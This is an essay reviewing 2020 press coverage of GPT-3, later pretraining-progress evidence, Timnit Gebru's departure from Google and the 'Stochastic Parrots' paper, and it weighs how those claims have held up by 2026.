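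Manjoo credited OpenAI with limiting access, vetting each application, requiring customers to disclose on all text that a bot had written it, and inviting outside researchers to study the model's biases. Manjoo reasonably concluded that this might be enough for now. OpenAI had been watching forums where people discuss fraud and misinformation, and Brown and colleagues reported no successful misuse of language models there since 2019. But the disclosure rule bound only OpenAI's customers, so it couldn't settle the question in the column's title once other developers had models as good.

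### Metz's article

The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* followed on November 24, 2020. Metz opened with Mckay Wrigley, a 23-year-old programmer who had given GPT-3 the name of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and the topic of creativity. Kaufman saw the resulting paragraph on Twitter and called it "Crazy accurate A.I." He was much less impressed when he chatted with the imitation himself.

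Jordan Singer, a designer at the payments company Square, got a more useful result by showing GPT-3 a few plain-English descriptions of smartphone apps, each with the matching code for a design tool called Figma. He could then describe a new app, such as one for sharing photos, and GPT-3 would write the code, which usually worked after a tweak or two. This was few-shot learning on a task OpenAI hadn't built GPT-3 to do, and Metz reported that it surprised even the system's designers.

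Jerome Pesenti, who led Facebook's AI lab, had called GPT-3 "unsafe" because it produced racist and sexist text when prompted about women, Black people, Jews and the Holocaust. OpenAI's own tests also found bias. GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested with a word for a man than with a word for a woman, and "terrorism" was among the words it most favored in text about Islam. Metz called OpenAI's warning filters Band-Aids on a problem that nobody quite knew how to solve. Biased language models came up again a week later, in the dispute over Timnit Gebru's exit from Google.

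Metz then compared GPT-3 with ELIZA, an automated psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. ELIZA followed a few simple rules and mostly turned what people typed into questions, but many users confided in it as if it were human. Metz argued that people were again seeing human qualities in a machine and overlooking its limits. That could explain Kaufman's first reaction, but not Singer's app, because whether code runs doesn't depend on how human the program that wrote it seems.

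Metz's article overstated the amount of web text GPT-3 learned from by a factor of five or six. He wrote that it had learned from books, Wikipedia and "nearly a trillion words" from the internet, and later changed this to "more than a trillion." The first phrase matches the paper's description of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, before OpenAI filtered it. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent. At 0.7 words per token, the 300 billion training tokens come to about 210 billion words, of which roughly 170 billion came from the web. That is still far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the error doesn't affect Metz's argument.

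### Liam Porr's blog

The most quoted experiment in the article was by Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. In late July he published several blog posts written with GPT-3. They drew 26,000 readers, 60 of whom subscribed, and only a few readers suspected that a machine had written them. One post, about how to get more done by thinking less, reached the top of Hacker News, a site where programmers vote on articles.

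Metz also reported that Porr wrote the headline and the first few sentences, chose the photo and cut some of the weaker sentences. A good headline and opening help a lot in winning votes on a site like Hacker News.

The numbers are weak evidence too. Sixty subscribers out of 26,000 is 0.23 percent, and we can't tell whether that's good without a similar blog written by a person. Nobody asked readers who they thought had written the posts, so others may have suspected a machine besides the few who said so. The experiment did show that a student with an editor's eye could use GPT-3 to produce something that many people would read. Porr didn't think GPT-3 was a big disinformation threat in the short term, because it still needed so much human help.

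### Did GPT-3 fail half the time?

"In practice, the system fails about as often as it succeeds," Metz wrote. The article gives little evidence for this. He said a request for ten paragraphs in Kaufman's style "might" produce five convincing ones, and he described flaws in code and conversation. That week, in *We're still smarter than computers*, an interview in the Times's On Tech newsletter, he guessed that an imitation of a Trump speech would go wrong "maybe five out of 10 times." This was an informed impression, since he had used GPT-3 and talked to many people who had, but he didn't give a count or say what qualified as a failure.

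"Half" was a fair warning to people who had seen only GPT-3's successes, but its measured success rate depended on the task. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71 percent of the questions correctly on one trivia test, beating systems trained specially for it, but only 30 percent on a test with more detailed questions about Wikipedia. It got 65 percent of old SAT analogy questions right, compared with 57 percent for the average college applicant. It could not reverse the letters of a word.

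Metz made his more important point in the newsletter, where he said that people overrate such systems by "cherry-picking the successful experiments." Suppose half of all outputs fail and each attempt is independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance of at least one good output is 99.9 percent. Even if only one output in ten is good, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting something worth posting. An impressive demonstration therefore shows that a model can do a task, but is very little evidence of how often it succeeds.

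The remedy is to say how the example was chosen. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, did this in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues from the summer of 2020. She called one story by GPT-3 "admittedly cherry-picked" and said another output was the first she got.

Metz asked whether a system that was right half the time could satisfy professionals. That depends on how easily they can check its work. Singer could run the code, see what was wrong and fix it. He thought a tool that got him 70 percent of the way would save a lot of tedious work. But someone who needs accurate facts about whales has to look up every sentence.

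### The forecasts, six years later

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research and now the head of its rival Anthropic, told Metz that more computing power and data could still improve the technique, but that the approach might be close to running out of "juice." He said further progress toward machines that mimic the brain would need new ideas, and compared it to a chemical reaction: "We have this one ingredient. But other ingredients are required as well."

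He was a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, which had made the same argument in more detail. It said pure prediction would probably reach its limits, and suggested learning goals from people, adding images, and using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of output that succeed more likely. However, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a 2021 workshop report, recorded that several participants thought the gains would continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

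By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading labs, far beyond Singer's photo app. Pretraining loss helps show how much of this came from better prediction. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it was the only training GPT-3 had in 2020. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model gets the first three words, and its loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate." A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

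In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The research group METR analyzed 13 of these models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 17 percent a year.

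For more than three years, OpenAI's progress in prediction seemed to be running out, but its models still got much better, mainly because of new methods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. It credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) has the clearest comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

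It is less clear why prediction then improved so quickly in 2026. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat years were due more to OpenAI's problems than to the limits of prediction, and the jump came from both scale and better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by industry standards, so the ratio may be different for the biggest models.

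No one can neatly divide the gains between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning builds on what a model has already learned from prediction. Pachocki argues that most newer methods draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. Still, there is enough evidence to judge Amodei's forecast. He was right that other ingredients were needed, and his paper had named the most important one. His worry about running out of juice was premature, though he had hedged it.

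Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told The New York Times that GPT-3 was fluent but did not "think in advance" or plan what it was going to say. This was a fair description of how GPT-3 behaved, though it would be a poor description of the reasoning models that came later. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the essays that Zimmermann and colleagues published, wrote that language models had many limits but that people might overcome them by coupling the models to other mechanisms, which is roughly what happened. He also thought human-level AI was probably decades away.

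In the On Tech interview in November 2020, Shira Ovide asked Metz whether the two of them would still have writing jobs in ten years. He wasn't worried in the short term, but he said that the technology kept getting better and might "over a long period of time make certain job sectors obsolete." He compared language models to self-driving cars, where the last bit of improvement is the hardest. His answer has held up fairly well so far, but AI has taken over much more of programming than the "repetitive, boring parts" he imagined.

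### Risks and a lawsuit

Both pieces named disinformation, bias and job losses as risks. Neither mentioned that people might lose control of AI, even though Metz was also reporting on the Rationalists, many of whom feared this. GPT-3 could produce text only when prompted, and OpenAI's paper didn't focus on loss of control either.

In December 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI without permission. The companies say that this is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The US government has backed them, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the judge had still not ruled on whether to decide the fair use question without a trial.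 By then the Times and the other publishers in the litigation were claiming rights in 10.8 million works.

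## Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, December 2020

Google cut off Timnit Gebru's access to her work email eight days after Metz's article on GPT-3 appeared. She co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had just written a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models. Gebru said she had been fired, but Google said she had resigned.

### Gebru and the Ethical AI team

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, left at 15 because of the war with Eritrea and later came to the United States as a refugee. She worked on audio circuits at Apple before her PhD at Stanford, where she trained software to recognize cars in Google Street View and used the cars to predict a neighborhood's income and voting patterns. She co-wrote *Gender Shades* and co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers. She joined Google from Microsoft in September 2018, according to *What Really Happened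 When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), the fullest account of the dispute.

Margaret Mitchell had started the team in late 2017 and offered to share its leadership with Gebru. The team had about a dozen members, including social scientists, and mainly did research, but it also tried to change Google's products. Gmail's suggested replies used to refer to an engineer as "he," and Google removed the gendered pronouns after a team member raised the problem. The team also helped persuade Google to sell only a limited facial recognition service, which identified public figures for vetted media companies, while Microsoft and Amazon sold services that the police could use.

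Both women criticized how Google treated its female and Black employees. A Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain topics for fear of an argument about race or gender. Gebru didn't deny that one such dispute had become heated, but she thought it had drawn attention to real problems.

### From the paper to the exit

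In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they decided to write a paper together. Gebru asked for Google's internal approval on October 7 and got it the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The authors then submitted the paper to a conference on fairness in computing. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the draft and had told Gebru he would learn from reading it.

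Simonite's account and Gebru's interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) give the following sequence:

- On Thursday, November 19, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru in a video meeting to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. The deadline was November 27.
- On November 26, Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that he was not allowed to send her. She wrote a six-page reply and sent it to Kacholia the next day.
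- On Monday, November 30, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.
- On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. She told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. In the other email, to an internal mailing list called Brain Women and Allies, she accused Google of silencing marginalized people.
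- On Wednesday, December 2, Kacholia rejected the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager." Gebru, who was on vacation in Texas, learned the news from a team member who asked whether she had resigned.

Dean told Google's researchers on Thursday, December 3, that the company respected Gebru's "decision to resign." Platformer published both his note and her email to the mailing list in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean complained that she had told hundreds of people to stop work on diversity programs. Her email made the narrower request that colleagues stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody acted on them. It also told them to look for ways to put outside pressure on Google's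 leaders.

On December 9, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologized to staff because Gebru's departure had "led some in our community to question their place at Google," and promised a review. In Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), Gebru responded that he regretted how things had played out but not what Google had done to her. The Times's follow-up, *Google chief apologizes for AI researcher's dismissal* (2020), noted that he hadn't said the company was wrong to hasten her exit.

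### The Times report of December 3

Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) read the mailing-list email and the paper, and interviewed Gebru. Google's spokesman declined to comment, so they relied on Dean's note for the company's account. This was strong evidence for a report published the day after her tweet, and they made clear that Gebru and Google disagreed about whether she had resigned.

They were less clear about the cause. Their headline was *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.* But the tweet that started the story, which CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) reprinted, said "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies." The report quoted her reason correctly and explained that her anger came from Google's treatment of the paper. It also seemed to treat her two emails as one. A reader would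 think she had offered to resign in the message to the mailing list, but she made that offer only in her email to Kacholia.

### Did she resign, and why did Google act?

Judging by the published messages, "fired" is a more accurate word than "resigned" for Gebru's exit. Both sides agree that she set conditions and said she would leave later if Google didn't meet them. She had offered to negotiate an exit, but Google ended her job that night, citing her conduct. It later said that it had "accepted and expedited" her resignation, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported. According to Vice, California law counts a worker as fired if she announces a date for leaving and her employer ends the job at once. Gebru had not named a date, so that rule doesn't fit her case exactly.

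Why Google wanted the paper withdrawn is less clear. Dean wrote in his note that the authors had shared it a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered the first point with data on earlier reviews, in which most approvals had come right before the deadline and 41 percent had come after it.

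On the second point, MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though the authors argued that such work had not done enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their references. Even if Dean was right that references were missing, authors normally fix this by adding them.

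The objections that Bengio read aloud also suggest a commercial motive. According to Gebru's notes, they included a complaint that the paper was too bleak about the technology, and a claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Google already used one such model, BERT, in its search engine. But Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, pointed out that OpenAI had discussed bias and energy use in its own paper on GPT-3, then its only commercial product. So a commercial motive doesn't by itself explain why Google couldn't tolerate a similar discussion.

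Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper. Some people at Google suspected a turf battle with other teams that worked on responsible AI. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper." Most likely, the paper started the dispute, and the mailing-list email and her conditions led Google to end it so abruptly.

### Protest, a second dismissal and new rules

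An open letter supporting Gebru had more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of December 4, nearly 600 of them from Google employees, according to Kahn's *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). It had more than 5,300 by December 9, including over 2,200 from Google, and about 6,900 by December 15, including over 2,600 from Google. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some researchers also refused to review Google's papers for conferences. On December 16, the remaining members of the Ethical AI team asked Pichai to rehire Gebru and remove Kacholia from their management chain, according to Fortune (2020).

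Google didn't rehire Gebru. In January 2021 it suspended Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. It fired her on February 19. The Times covered the firing in *A second Google A.I. researcher says the company fired her*, which included Google's statement that she had broken its code of conduct. Google also accused her of taking confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender.

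That same week Google put Marian Croak, a senior Black engineer, in charge of all its responsible AI teams, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021). Dean said the review of Gebru's exit was complete and he was sorry Google had not handled it with more sensitivity. Google would now consider progress on diversity when evaluating its top executives, which was close to the accountability Gebru had asked for in her email.

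Gebru had asked for reviewers to explain themselves. Google instead changed its research review to give lawyers and product teams more say over what its scientists could publish on sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers had played down the problems described in another paper on language models. Bengio left for Apple, and the fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor.

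Metz (2021) returned to the subject on March 15, 2021, in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, which argued that a mostly white and male workforce was building its biases into AI. The article opened at an AI conference in 2016, where, according to Simonite, Gebru had met only six other Black people among thousands. The examples in Simonite's article support a slightly different explanation, that biases mostly come from the training data and a narrow workforce is less likely to notice them. Deborah Raji, a young Black programmer at the start-up Clarifai, had helped build a pornography filter that flagged too many photos of people of color, because such people appeared more often in the pornographic training images than in the others.

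### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The paper appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The Times had correctly reported that Gebru wrote it with six other researchers, four of them at Google, but the published version lists only four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell," a pseudonym for Mitchell. In slides from that September, titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who had worked with Gebru at Google. Their names came off the paper after Google demanded that its employees' names be removed.

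"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviews earlier research and contains no experiments of its own. It argues that the field should stop treating larger models as the obvious way forward.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money that large language models require. It cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that an automated search through many possible model designs had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. Training BERT once, by contrast, took about as much energy as one passenger's share of a flight across the United States. The paper added that wealthy companies and English speakers got most of the benefits, while people in places such as the Maldives would suffer most from climate change.

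Dean's complaint about missing efficiency research had some merit here. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated that the search had emitted about 3 tons, nearly 90 times less than Strubell's estimate, partly because Google had run it on small models and efficient chips. But this correction came out after Bender and colleagues' paper, so they could not have cited it.

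The second argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was that even a huge collection of web text underrepresents people with less internet access and people who leave popular sites because of harassment. Filtering the text then makes the imbalance worse. OpenAI had selected web pages for GPT-3 by their similarity to pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men. Another popular dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removed pages by gay and transgender people. Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find such problems, so the paper proposed collecting only as much as a project could afford to document.

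The Reddit figure is indirect evidence, since it describes the site's users and not the people who wrote the linked pages. The proposal would also have greatly limited developers, and the paper didn't estimate by how much. A developer who followed the proposal strictly could probably not have built GPT-3.

They next argued that language models were drawing effort away from better research. About 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Researchers were competing for high scores on tests of understanding, but other studies had shown that models could pass some of these tests by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. This competition, they argued, left less time for work on smaller datasets or on languages with little text online.

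"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its last argument, which is that language pairs words with meanings but a language model gets only the words. The model therefore learns which words tend to go together "without any reference to meaning," like a parrot that repeats phrases. ("Stochastic" means that chance plays a part.) Readers are used to text that somebody meant, so they supply the meaning themselves and may trust it too much. As an example of the danger, the paper cites a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them," and Israeli police arrested him.

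### How the paper looks in 2026

Later research has supported the warnings about bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard English and asked about the writers. The models, including GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had made the models less openly racist but had not removed this bias.

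Documentation has become worse in at least one important case. OpenAI described the sources of GPT-3's training text in 2020, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, so outsiders can't identify the text to check it.

The authors' largest energy figure was wrong, but they were right that energy use would grow. They had also warned that running a model for its users might eventually take more energy than training it. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and it expected their use to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. That total covers all the work data centers do, not just language models.

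The argument about misdirected research has held up worst. Companies kept building on large language models, which can now complete long programming tasks. A model can't complete such tasks by exploiting accidental clues in a test, because the code has to run. Nobody can know what researchers would have achieved with the same money and smaller datasets, but it is hard to argue that large models were a dead end.

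"Parrot" is also a poor description of what current models can do. In an interview published by The Markup, Gebru explained that a parrot can impress people with coherent sentences when it "is really just repeating things." Models that write working programs for new problems do more than repeat. The premise that a model learns only from the form of language is also out of date, because developers now also train models on images and, through reinforcement learning, on whether their code works.

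These results don't settle whether the models understand anything. Bender and colleagues defined meaning partly by a speaker's intention to communicate, and a program can be useful without having intentions. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a former member of Gebru's team, still describe chatbots as producing text without understanding it. Hinton disagrees, arguing that a model must understand a sentence to predict its next word well. Gebru's objection in The Markup was more practical. She wanted people to describe specific capabilities instead of calling models "intelligent", because she thought the word helped companies avoid responsibility for building safe systems. That is good advice even for people who think the models understand, but it also requires critics to update their descriptions as the capabilities change.
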